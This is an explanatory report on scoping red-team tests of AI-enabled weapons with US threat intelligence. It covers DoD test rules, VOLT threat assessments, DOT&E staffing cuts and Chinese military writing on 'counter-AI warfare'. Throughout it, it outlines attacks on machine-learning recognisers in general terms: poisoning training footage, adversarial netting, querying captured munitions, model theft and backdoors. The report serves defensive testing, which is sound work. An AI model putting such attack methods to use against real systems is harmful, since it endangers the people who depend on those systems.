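# Using threat intelligence to scope red teams for AI-enabled weapons

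## Testing AI-enabled weapons against an enemy

In a hypothetical example, the US Army plans to buy a few thousand loitering munitions, small aircraft with warheads that circle over a battlefield while software searches their camera images for armoured vehicles to strike. Before the Army buys them, testers have to find out whether the software still picks out the right vehicles when an enemy is working hard to fool it. To design that test, they have to decide what they need to know about the enemy.

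The result of testing an AI-enabled weapon means little until the testers say which enemy they assumed. A militia with a week's warning might try paint, netting and plywood decoys. A state that has recovered a dozen crashed munitions and studied them in a laboratory could try much more, so a weapon that works well against the militia might fail against the state. American testers get their description of the enemy from the intelligence agencies, chiefly through the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, an official assessment of the threats to one acquisition program. A red team, a group of testers who attack a system as an adversary would and under agreed rules, then plays the enemy.

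Here, an AI-enabled weapon is one that uses machine learning for part of its sensing, target recognition, navigation or decision-making. Counter-AI is anything an enemy does deliberately to make a military AI system fail, to mislead it, or to steal its model or data. The buyer is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War (DoW) since 2025. Recent documents use both names and both abbreviations.

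### Who tests a weapon, and how

Developmental testing comes first. The program office (the government team that manages the purchase) and the contractor check whether the weapon meets its specification, and engineers fix what doesn't work. For the invented munition, testers would score the recogniser on thousands of stored pictures, then fly the munition over a range with a few parked vehicles.

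Operational testing is more demanding because ordinary soldiers use the weapon on a realistic mission, with weather, confusion and opposition. An operational test agency outside the program office plans and runs these tests, because people who have spent years developing a weapon are not the best judges of whether it works. The Army's agency is the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and the other services have their own. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office, oversees this testing for major weapons. According to the watchdog group POGO, Congress created the office in 1983 to assess whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production begins, and to report the findings to Congress and the public.

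Live-fire testing originally meant shooting real munitions at a vehicle to see how it and its crew would fare (survivability), or shooting a new weapon at real targets to see what it destroyed (lethality). The Department of Defense now uses the term much more broadly. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main rulebook for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, DOT&E gives cyber survivability as an example, so a test can count as live fire even if nobody fires anything. This matters because the manual's firmest requirement on counter-AI is under the live-fire heading, and a reader who looked only under operational testing would miss it.

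Machine learning makes every one of these tests harder. Developers don't write rules for recognising a tank, but show a model many labelled pictures and correct its errors until its internal numbers, called parameters, produce mostly right answers. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and a person can rarely interpret them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams without binding them, says that small changes in the input can change the output, that behaviour depends in complicated ways on the training data, and that developers keep altering the system during testing. It also says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that test teams have trouble generalising from the tests they do run.

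That last difficulty exists even without an enemy. If a recogniser makes a thousand correct identifications on a desert range, the Army learns something about how it performs in deserts but less about how it performs in snow. An enemy makes the difficulty worse by deliberately looking for the recogniser's weak spots.

### What a red team does

A red team can try any attack that might succeed, which is a good way to find flaws. Or it can limit itself to attacks that a particular adversary has the knowledge, equipment and time to carry out. This is called threat emulation, and it is a better guide to what would happen in a war. A red team's report is hard to interpret if it doesn't say which approach the team took.

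The Pentagon's cyber testing starts with a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. The testers work openly with the people who built and run the system. They get documents, accounts and network diagrams, scan for weaknesses, try to exploit some of them, and hand over a list. On a hypothetical munition that soldiers launch from a tablet, they might find that the tablet accepts software updates without checking who sent them. Testers can recognize this weakness without assuming anything about the enemy, and the program office can fix it before the next phase.

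The adversarial assessment comes after that. Soldiers carry out a realistic mission with the weapon while a red team attacks it, and the soldiers and their network defenders try to notice, respond and carry on. The testers want to know what the attack does to the mission. Did the munitions hit the wrong vehicles, arrive late, or stay on the ground? Here the choice of enemy governs the result. A red team with a month and no inside knowledge will often produce a reassuring answer, and the reassurance is worth about as much as the assumption that the real enemy would have a month and no inside knowledge too. (Red teams are also in short supply, which tends to push in the same direction.)

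Both phases were developed around computer networks, and attacks on machine-learning models only partly fit them. For example, a tank crew could stop the recogniser from identifying their tank by throwing patterned netting over its turret. This involves no network intrusion for defenders to detect, and a red team of excellent hackers might never think of it.

### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

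Paragraph 3.4 of the manual, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, requires survivability and lethality testing of AI-enabled systems to "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Testers must also consider the larger attack surface (the places where an attacker can get at a system) that the data, the model and the sensors create.

The manual's glossary defines each of the four named attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker tries to produce bad outcomes by manipulating the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model. An enemy might plant doctored footage of its own tanks on the video channels where a contractor collects training pictures, so that the recogniser learns to ignore any tank with a certain marking.

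Interrogation means querying an AI system to get information from it. For example, engineers with a captured munition could show its camera ten thousand pictures and record which ones it classifies as tanks.

Evasion is an attempt to deceive an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or doesn't do its job. The tank crew with the patterned netting is a clear example.

DOT&E defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques. An enemy who had stolen the munition's image files, for example, might run software over them to learn which vehicles the Americans had photographed and from what angles. Researchers in machine-learning security more often use the word for stealing a model, typically by querying it until the attacker can build a copy. The manual's definition doesn't cover model theft, and the glossary has no separate entry for it, although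 it is surely among the things a state would most like to achieve. A tester could probably include it under interrogation or under "counter-AI techniques", which the glossary leaves undefined, but naming it in the test plan would be safer.

The attacks also build on one another. Through interrogation, the engineers at the workbench learn which pattern the crew should print on its netting for evasion. A red team that tries evasion without time for interrogation imitates a much weaker enemy than one that does both, even though each team could truthfully report that it had tested evasion.

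Paragraph 3.4 requires testers to include the attacks but does not specify how skilled the attacker should be, what the attacker should know beforehand, or how long the attack should last. An afternoon with some printed camouflage would arguably meet the requirement, and a year-long campaign by forty specialists might too. In practice, these details have to come from the threat assessment and the adversary profile that testers write from it.

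Other parts of the manual help a red team. The program manager must give the test organisations access to training data and the model's technical specifications. The test organisations are to work with the program manager on contract terms that would give access to the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the developer's training methods. An enemy would have to steal or reconstruct all this, but a red team can start with it if the contract includes it. A program office that doesn't ask for the parameters before signing may find them expensive to obtain later. The manual also calls for an independent test dataset, which testers never share with the developer, so that nobody can tune the recogniser to it. The test strategy must list the measurements that testers will need to repeat after fielding, because a pass may not hold as the system evolves and the threat changes.

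The manual has a large gap, because paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, the method of labelled pictures, as the most mature area. It therefore covers the invented munition's recogniser, but would only partly cover a version that had learned to steer by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or that took its orders through a language model. Such a weapon would still be tested, since DoD Instruction 5000.98, the department's general instruction on operational and live-fire testing, is not specific to AI. But its testers would have no AI-specific rules for the part that most needs them. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, since the manual also tells test planners to account for hallucinations, a failing of generative models. It was a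 cautious choice in 2024, but it looks more awkward each year.

### Adaptive adversaries and DoD Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms with a human operator. As a directive, it outranks DoD manuals. Much of the public argument about it concerns human judgment over the use of force, but it also contains a clause about the enemy, and that clause has changed.

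The first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required testing rigorous enough to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." The January 2023 version keeps this requirement and adds that the adversaries will be taking realistic and practicable countermeasures.

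The addition helps a red team. An adaptive adversary could be one who changes general tactics as a war goes on, but an adversary who takes countermeasures is responding to this weapon in particular. A test without such countermeasures clearly falls short of the policy. However, the qualifiers let a program office object to a proposed attack it dislikes by arguing that no real enemy would bother with it or could manage it. The red team then needs evidence that a real enemy could and would carry out the attack, and judging what is practicable for a foreign military depends on intelligence.

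The 2023 wording may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the department would mitigate that risk if the new text sped up fielding or compressed testing. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The 90 days ran out on September 3. No news of a new version had surfaced by early December, though one may exist. Until one appears, the 2023 text is the one to work from.

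The rewrite could also change which systems the clause covers. CSIS would like the department to treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone or munition. If the department agreed, testers would have to consider countermeasures against a lot of software that runs only in headquarters.

### Where the rules and the office stand in late 2026

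The test manuals are due for revision as well. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of director, promised to work with other Pentagon offices to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals" (T&E is test and evaluation). The introduction gives no date and doesn't single out any manual, so anyone planning a test should look for a newer issue of DoD Manual 5000.101 before relying on a paragraph number.

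The direction of test reform is clearer than its timetable. Quade wants to remove the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from a program's whole life. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has called for similar changes in a review of test policy. It wants testers involved in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds, and continual input from users. The department agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

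This could help or hurt counter-AI testing. A red team that gets access to the recogniser two years earlier has more time to work on it, and developers can still retrain the model cheaply at that stage. But data from a contractor's own tests will seldom include a determined enemy, and a large volume of it could make a limited adversarial assessment look more thorough than it was. Quade also asked for sustained investment in test facilities that can emulate enemy systems with AI in them, which suggests that the present ones can't do it well enough.

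DOT&E, the office that would enforce any of this, has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. He argued that its "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* feared the loss of independent oversight. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026.

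| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The cyber program has nearly recovered, which should help adversarial assessments. The land warfare group has not, and an Army munition like the invented one would presumably be assigned to one of its five staff. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that the cuts had left them with more programs, programs in fields they don't know, or both. They also expected a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Most of their colleagues had just left, which probably made them more pessimistic, but GAO itself concluded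 that the reductions limit the depth and breadth of oversight. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workload.

The number of programs DOT&E oversees has also dropped. GAO counts 265 on the oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025, and attributes the drop to several factors. (POGO reports a drop from 251 to 152.) The list matters for AI-enabled weapons because DOT&E must approve any exception from DoD Manual 5000.101 for a program on it. Programs that aren't on the list must still follow the manual, but it doesn't give DOT&E a veto over their exceptions, so the decision to skip the interrogation tests falls to people with a schedule to keep.

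New AI-enabled weapons may be especially likely to end up in that position, since many will come through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that bypasses some of the usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of this track. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's list held 15 of the track's roughly 110 active programs as of February 2026. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire requirements, and paragraph 3.4 is a live-fire requirement.

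Outsiders will also find it harder to follow the testing. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, and the department cited operational security as the reason. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to demand an explanation. The files were still on the department's site on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has since posted links to them.

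## What a validated threat assessment says and how it is kept current

The threat assessments behind weapons tests, called VOLT reports, are classified, and the Pentagon keeps even its sample copies on two classified networks. But most of the rules for writing them are public, so an outsider can work out roughly what a tester will find in one and what will probably be missing.

According to the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), which is optional guidance for program managers, analysts assemble a VOLT report from threat modules, each a standing assessment of one kind of threat, and explain how each module applies to the weapon. A VOLT report for the invented loitering munition would probably cover the air defences that might shoot it down, the jammers that might cut its data link and the hackers who might get into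 the launch tablet. A tester would also hope it covered attempts to fool the recogniser.

### From the STAR to the VOLT

The VOLT report replaced the System Threat Assessment Report (STAR). AcqNotes, a reference site for acquisition staff, describes the STAR as an assessment of an adversary's ability to neutralise or degrade a system under development.

A large program went through several threat assessments. Analysts began with a preliminary paper, which AcqNotes' *Initial Threat Environment Assessment* describes as comparing the military's needs with the enemy capabilities likely at initial operational capability (the point when the first units can use the weapon). That paper informed the first System Threat Assessment Report (STAR) at Milestone A, the decision to start maturing the technology. Major programs then needed a validated STAR at Milestone B, which opens full engineering development,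 and another at Milestone C, which opens production. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, also validated broad "capstone" assessments of subjects such as land warfare and missile defence. AcqNotes now marks the capstone assessments as deleted, and threat modules seem to serve a similar purpose in smaller pieces.

STARs often lacked details that testers needed. DOT&E's *Threat Representation* sent planners to other intelligence documents for them. Its sample test-plan text suggests how little could reach the test team. For a weapon called Sea Shark, the sample gives the year of validation, 2013, and lists the five threats of most interest. One entry reads, in full, "GPS jammers", and another "Cyber security exploitation". A red team can't tell from the cyber entry whether to imitate an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

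The VOLT report was meant to fix a different problem, which was that intelligence reached programs too slowly. In January 2015 the Pentagon's acquisition chief began reforms that included an online threat library and a VOLT report linked to it. According to GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016), officials had tried both on several programs by June 2016, including a new naval radar and the planned replacement for the JSTARS surveillance aircraft. Presumably, analysts can update a module once and every program that relies on it can use the new version.

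### How analysts put a VOLT report together

For the invented munition, the work would start with the program's acquisition intelligence analyst, who links the program office to the intelligence agencies. The analyst would enter a formal request, called a production requirement, in COLISEUM, an online system. The Department of Defense guidebook urges program offices to submit these requests even if the agencies may not have time to answer, because unmet requests help the agencies argue for more resources.

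A Threat Steering Group then meets with members from the program office, the analyst, testers, and people from DIA or a service intelligence center. (The U.S. Army had a group by that name in the STAR years.) DOT&E joins if it oversees the program. The group identifies the weapon's key performance parameters (the requirements it can't do without), its critical components, and the threats that matter to them.

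This meeting may matter more for counter-AI testing than any later step. If the group lists the warhead, the motor and the data link as critical but treats the recogniser as just software inside the camera, nobody will ask the agencies which adversaries might attack the recogniser. The testers are part of the group and can get it onto the list.

Next, an intelligence production center writes the report. For a ground weapon, this would probably be the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center. The most recent public account of threat modules comes from the U.S. Space Force, in a February 2026 instruction attached to its *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026). Each module projects a threat 20 years ahead and gives the defence intelligence agencies' agreed position on its topic. DIA tasks the center with updating its modules at least every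 two years.

The author has to connect the modules to the weapon. Suppose a module on electronic warfare describes a truck-mounted jammer with a range of 30 kilometres. The author would work out whether the munition flies within that range, for how long, and whether it still needs its data link by then. This analysis is the most useful part of the report for a tester, but it may be becoming less of a requirement. The 2021 guidebook defines a VOLT report as including an explanation of each module's relevance to the program, while the Space Force instruction says VOLTs "can include additional tailoring" for that purpose. Under the looser wording, a set of modules without that explanation might qualify as a VOLT report.

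Who validates the report depends on the program's size and who makes the decisions about it. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*, DIA validates reports for the largest programs when the Pentagon's top acquisition official makes the decisions about them (category ID), and for the equivalent information systems (IAM). The service validates reports for large programs that it runs itself (IC and IAC) and for all smaller programs.

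The invented munition would be in the smaller group. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) gives the legal threshold for a major program as more than $525 million for research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. If the Army spent $200 million on development and $600 million on 4,000 munitions at $150,000 each, both figures would be below the threshold. Unless the defense secretary designated it a major program anyway, the Army would validate the threat assessment for a weapon it wants to buy. That check is less independent, but the assessment needn't be worse, since the Army's analysts may well know more about foreign tanks than anyone at DIA.

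The report then has to be kept current. GAO found in 2016 that intelligence inputs were generally due before Milestone A, with updates or checks before Milestones B and C. The Army at that time also transferred responsibility for threat assessments from one command to another around Milestone B, and informal knowledge can easily be lost in such a transfer. Operational testing takes place after Milestone C, so the last scheduled update may come a year or more before the red team starts work.

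### What "validated" certifies

The main rule on validation, DIA Instruction 5000.002, is on a classified network. The closest public text is probably the definition of "authoritative" intelligence that the Department of the Air Force uses. An authoritative product comes from the organisation that the defence intelligence agencies recognise as the authority on that kind of information. Its staff have vetted the product and settled disagreements about it, and the analysis relies on trusted tools and processes.

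Validating a threat assessment certifies that the responsible analysts agree its judgement follows from the intelligence they have. It doesn't prove that the enemy has the capability or will use it against this weapon.

Suppose analysts judge in the munition's VOLT report that a certain state is likely to issue, by 2032, netting designed to defeat image recognition. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If perfectly calibrated analysts made ten such judgements at 70 percent, about three would turn out wrong, even if all ten had been properly validated.

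A tester should therefore ask what evidence supports a judgement. The Air Force wants program offices to trace how analysts derived an assessment, and calls this critically important "when forecasting threats that do not exist yet." If the judgement about netting is based on a captured sample, the red team can copy the sample. If it is based on three papers from a foreign university, the red team has to guess what a finished product would look like, and should say so in its report.

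Validation also doesn't mean that the list of threats is complete. A threat may be absent because analysts looked and found nothing, because the steering group never asked, or because no center considers the subject its own. The last of these is a real possibility for counter-AI. Printed netting might belong to the experts on ground forces, a stolen model to the cyber analysts, and a laboratory that studies captured munitions to the people who follow foreign science. It isn't obvious from the public rules who would put the three together. (The Pentagon also validates the equipment that imitates enemy systems in tests, but that is a separate procedure.)

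### Critical intelligence parameters

The Threat Steering Group also reviews or adds critical intelligence parameters. Each one is a level of enemy capability that would endanger the weapon's performance if exceeded. Intelligence staff call exceeding that level a breach, and it should prompt a review of the program.

Suppose the invented munition has to recognise at least 85 percent of tanks at 1,000 metres in daylight. A poor parameter would be "the enemy develops ways to defeat AI target recognition", because nobody could tell when that had happened. The Department of the Air Force wants parameters built around specific quantities, types and technical characteristics of a particular foreign capability. A better one for the munition, also invented, would be:

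> The adversary has issued at least one armoured brigade with a vehicle covering that lowers recognition of its main tank below 60 percent at 1,000 metres in daylight.

An intelligence center watches for a breach and notifies the program if one occurs. *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the Department of Defense instruction that governs intelligence support to weapon programs, then requires the program manager to convene a Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to a weapon's requirements and design. For the munition, the board might have the contractor retrain the recogniser or add a thermal camera. The instruction's stated goal is to forecast the enemy's progress and pay for upgrades before a breach can happen.

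This works best for things analysts can measure from a distance. The Air Force's examples are radar cross-section, armour thickness and acoustic characteristics. With the invented parameter, analysts might see from satellite images that a brigade has new netting, but they would need a piece of the netting and a copy of the recogniser to tell whether it pushes recognition below 60 percent. They may well have neither. The Army could add an earlier tripwire that is easier to observe, such as the adversary recovering five intact munitions. The adversary could then start working on the recogniser, though the recovery wouldn't show that they had beaten it.

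The absence of a breach notice is also weak evidence that no breach has occurred. The Air Force asks its intelligence centers to monitor continuously but describes this monitoring as "resource dependent", and it expects them to warn of approaching breaches only when they can.

### Which programs need a VOLT report

A program's acquisition pathway, the set of rules under which it buys the weapon, largely determines whether it needs a VOLT report. The 2021 Department of Defense guidebook requires a system-specific report for every major capability acquisition (the standard pathway for weapons) and for every program on DOT&E's oversight list. For other programs, it mainly suggests products that analysts could supply. The table shows the four pathways most relevant to an AI-enabled weapon. The Army's threat test support package, in the last column, describes the threat for use in testing.

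| Pathway | Own VOLT report | Critical intelligence parameters | Army threat test support package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major capability acquisition | Required | Suggested | Suggested |
| Middle tier (rapid prototyping and fielding) | Required only if on DOT&E's list | Suggested | Suggested |
| Urgent capability acquisition | Required only if on DOT&E's list | Suggested | Suggested |
| Software acquisition | Required only if on DOT&E's list | Suggested | Not suggested |

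According to AcqNotes, the official who approves a program's milestones can waive the report, but DOT&E must also agree if the program is on the oversight list.

The blank for software could matter more than it seems if the Army bought the munition's airframe through one program and its recogniser through a separate software program. The recogniser, which is the part most exposed to counter-AI, would then be on the pathway that gives testers the least threat material.

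The guidebook describes a VOLT report as potentially valuable to faster programs (middle-tier and urgent) if the intelligence agencies can produce one, which suggests that they often can't. Without one, the program's analyst can write an unvalidated assessment from finished intelligence, raw reporting and open sources. The guidebook says only that these assessments are often "preferable to no threat Intel at all." They may have an advantage for counter-AI, since much of the relevant research is published and an analyst who doesn't need formal validation can use it quickly. However, a program manager who dislikes the resulting test can more easily dispute the threat it is based on.

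The U.S. Space Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, which buys space systems on short schedules, has a more structured arrangement. Its analysts request a tailored threat assessment for every new program. They also judge the risk of going without intelligence support, considering competing demands on the agencies, and write a threat support plan for any program that needs it.

### What the 2025–2026 reforms changed

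On August 20, 2025, the defense secretary ordered a reform of the joint requirements process, by which the military decides what new weapons must be able to do. The next day, the Joint Chiefs issued a plan to close or convert the existing system, known as JCIDS. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records that a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the JCIDS policy on January 15, 2026. It also lists an April 8 revision of the general instruction on acquisition pathways.

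The requirement for a VOLT report appears to have survived the replacement of JCIDS. The U.S. Space Force instruction issued in February, a month after that change, still requires a unique report for major capability acquisitions and for programs on DOT&E's list. This is good evidence for the Space Force but weaker evidence for the other services, particularly because the Space Force took the wording from a 2023 edition of the guidebook. An Army program office should check the April revision before relying on the older rule.

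The rules for critical intelligence parameters are less clear. The February instruction still directs the Space Force's intelligence center to handle breaches according to the JCIDS manual. A memorandum of April 16 refers instead to "Capability Intelligence Parameters" and to Joint Staff guidance, without explaining whether the new name reflects a change in substance. It also requires the Space Force's intelligence staff to certify that threat intelligence has informed every requirement, whatever the pathway. This might increase attention to threats in fast programs, but a certificate contains much less information than a VOLT report, and the memorandum expires after a year.

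DOT&E's oversight list has shrunk by about a third, a less noticed change that may affect more weapons. A middle-tier program that drops off the list is also no longer automatically entitled to a VOLT report.

### What GAO found in 2016

All these procedures depend on a fairly small number of people, and the best public study of them is now ten years old. At Congress's request, GAO reviewed from December 2015 to November 2016 how the Pentagon brought intelligence into weapon programs (GAO-17-10). The auditors read the rules, interviewed officials and watched demonstrations of new tools. They also questioned six large programs, two each from the Navy and the Air Force and one each from the Army and the Marine Corps. GAO warned that these six couldn't be taken to represent all 80 programs in the major-program portfolio.

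The auditors counted 243 positions that provided intelligence support to acquisition programs in the Air Force, 73 in the Army, 59 in the Navy and 11 in the Marine Corps. There was no department-wide certification for this work. The Air Force certified its staff and required specific training. The Army's course was optional because money for travel and training was short, and the Navy had no service-wide formal training. Some of the staff in these positions could take acquisition courses only when seats were left over.

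GAO also found problems with intelligence mission data, the radar signatures, maps and similar information that a weapon needs to work. A recogniser similarly needs pictures of foreign vehicles. Programs had to list the data they needed, but nobody required them to rank it by importance, and a senior steering group created to oversee the matter had never met. DIA also had no plan for collecting feedback from users of its online threat library. The department accepted all of GAO's recommendations.

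The study predates the general use of VOLT reports, and GAO examined staffing, procedures and tools without judging whether any threat assessment was right. Some of what it found has since changed. For example, the Air Force now expects analysts in designated posts to finish a certification program within 18 months. But in a later review of the Missile Defense Agency, GAO again recommended closer work with the intelligence agencies, on setting priorities for threat assessments and validating threat models. The department agreed with that recommendation too.

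### The FY2025 revisions

VOLT reports may be starting to account for AI. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, covers the work of a joint DOT&E and DIA team that has supplied testers with intelligence since 2000. That year the team reviewed one unnamed program's classified VOLT report to update it for current cyber threats and address vulnerabilities that AI and machine learning, 5G and cloud computing had introduced. The revised version now informs the program's test planning.

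This is encouraging, but it's only one program, and the description covers only cyber threats. Nothing public shows whether the revision also covered attacks that need no network intrusion, such as the patterned netting.

The team also took part in a review of the VOLT report for the Missile Defense System, where it identified emerging threats and passed DOT&E's concerns to the report's author to make the next version more useful. Testers elsewhere could likewise take their questions and concerns to the relevant VOLT report's author.

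### Reading the report as a tester

The age of a threat assessment is the easiest thing to check, but the material in it can be older than the date on the cover. Suppose analysts finish a module on camouflage in January 2028. The Army uses that module when it updates the munition's VOLT report in December 2029, just before Milestone C, and the operational test begins in April 2031. Everyone has kept to the schedule, yet the camouflage material is more than three years old when the red team uses it. A newer module has probably been in the threat library since early 2030, so a tester should look up the date of each module separately.

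Each judgement also applies to a particular time. AcqNotes says the VOLT report supports a comparison with likely threats at initial operational capability, which for the munition might be 2032. The Department of Defense instruction requires test plans to look at least ten years beyond that, to 2042. Nobody can predict much about image recognition in 2042, so a red team will tend to rely on the firmer assessment for 2032. But when the munition is first fielded, an enemy will probably not yet have had one to examine. Serious work against the recogniser may begin a few months later, when soldiers start recovering wrecks and sending them to a laboratory.

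"AI" in a threat assessment can also refer to the enemy's systems rather than the weapon's. Much of the DOT&E chapter is about enemy systems that use AI. The team looked into 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare, wrote 19 reports, and is building models of jammers and radars that adapt as they operate. A jammer that uses machine learning to pick its frequencies threatens the munition's data link, and a VOLT report might well discuss it at length. A program manager could then think the report has dealt with AI, even if it contains nothing about deceiving the recogniser with methods such as the netting, which is printed cloth with no computer in it.

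The closest thing to counter-AI in the chapter concerns the Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, which Army Futures Command was preparing to test. A Pentagon test center found that it could imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, the sensor that measures distances with light. Someone had to identify this attack on the vehicle's perception as a threat before anyone could plan a test for it.

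If the munition's VOLT report has nothing comparable, the program's analyst can file a production requirement with narrow questions, such as whether the adversary has recovered similar munitions, which laboratory would receive them, and how many people work there. The Department of the Air Force tells its analysts to turn gaps like these into requests for new intelligence collection, and suggests the test plan as one place to record how the program intends to close them. The Army's testers could do the same, so that readers of their results can see which details about the enemy came from intelligence and which the red team had to supply.

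## What is publicly known about state programs to defeat military AI

The analyst for the invented munition may ask which foreign laboratories study ways to fool image recognition and get no answer before the test plan is due. The testers can still learn a fair amount from public sources about what China and Russia would like to do to an opponent's AI, but much less about how well either country could do it.

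The public evidence is of four main kinds, ordered here from weakest to strongest as a guide to capability. Military writing is the weakest because an author can describe a method that nobody has built. Published research shows that somebody made a method work, at least in a laboratory. A procurement notice shows that a military was prepared to pay for something, and use in the field shows that troops have it and sometimes that it works. The order is rough, since a detailed research paper can be more useful to a tester than a vague purchase notice.

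### Using AI and defeating AI

As in threat assessments, "AI" in public sources often means the enemy's own systems. For example, Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defence. That gives a red team nothing to try against the munition's recogniser. (If the researchers did it by collecting the American models' answers, though, they were practising something close to model theft.)

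"Cognitive warfare," which mainly targets people, causes similar confusion. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes it as combining AI, data analysis and psychological operations to manipulate an enemy's perceptions and decisions.

Weapons against drones are harder to classify because those described here do not depend on a weakness in machine learning. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) covers a high-power microwave weapon that the Chinese arms maker NORINCO has for use against drone swarms. It would probably bring down the invented munition however good the recogniser was. A 2021 essay on unmanned warfare in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, took its example from Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenia answered Azerbaijani drones with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

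A tester can ask whether a countermeasure would work just as well if a person were watching the camera feed. A missile would, but netting with a pattern that hides a tank only from software would not, so the netting clearly belongs in a counter-AI test. Decoys and ordinary camouflage can deceive both people and software, and a test should include them because an enemy already has them.

### What Chinese military authors write

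The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has discussed the weaknesses of military AI in print for years. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on large amounts of data were still fragile when fed poisoned data, and remarked that breaking into and sabotaging an enemy's systems is normal in war. The article was about the dangers of using AI in war, so it shows that Chinese officers could read about the problem in 2020, but not that anyone was working on an attack.

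Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a May 2025 PLA Daily article that set out a scheme for "counter-AI warfare". The article divided an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable approach is to attack all three at once.

Attacks on data include inserting junk or corrupted examples and changing what the sensors pick up. For example, a vehicle might carry coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, as well as its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use specially made inputs to exploit a model's weak points. An enemy can also attack computing power by physical or cyber means, or tie it up by flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise. Defense One also cites a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed data pollution, "reversal", backdoors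 and adversarial attacks.

A tester can compare this with the four attacks in DoD Manual 5000.101. The corrupted examples are data poisoning, and the specially made inputs are evasion. Other PLA commentators urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, which is roughly what the manual calls interrogation. Stealing a model, the manual's fourth attack, isn't clearly on the list, although "reversal" might mean working out a model's contents from its answers. Attacks on computing power aren't among the manual's four. They would matter less for the invented munition, which carries its own computer, unless the enemy could reach the servers where the contractor retrains the recogniser.

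CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study, finds the same themes elsewhere in Chinese writing, where authors argue that militaries will try to influence an adversary's perceptions by denying, degrading and manipulating its data and algorithms, and by degrading its computing systems.

Two of these sources may draw on the same PLA Daily article, so a tester who treated them as separate confirmations might be counting it twice. One is Defense One's discussion of the article, which PLA Daily published in May 2025. The other is the press article announced in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), a notice the think tank posted on May 21 of that year.

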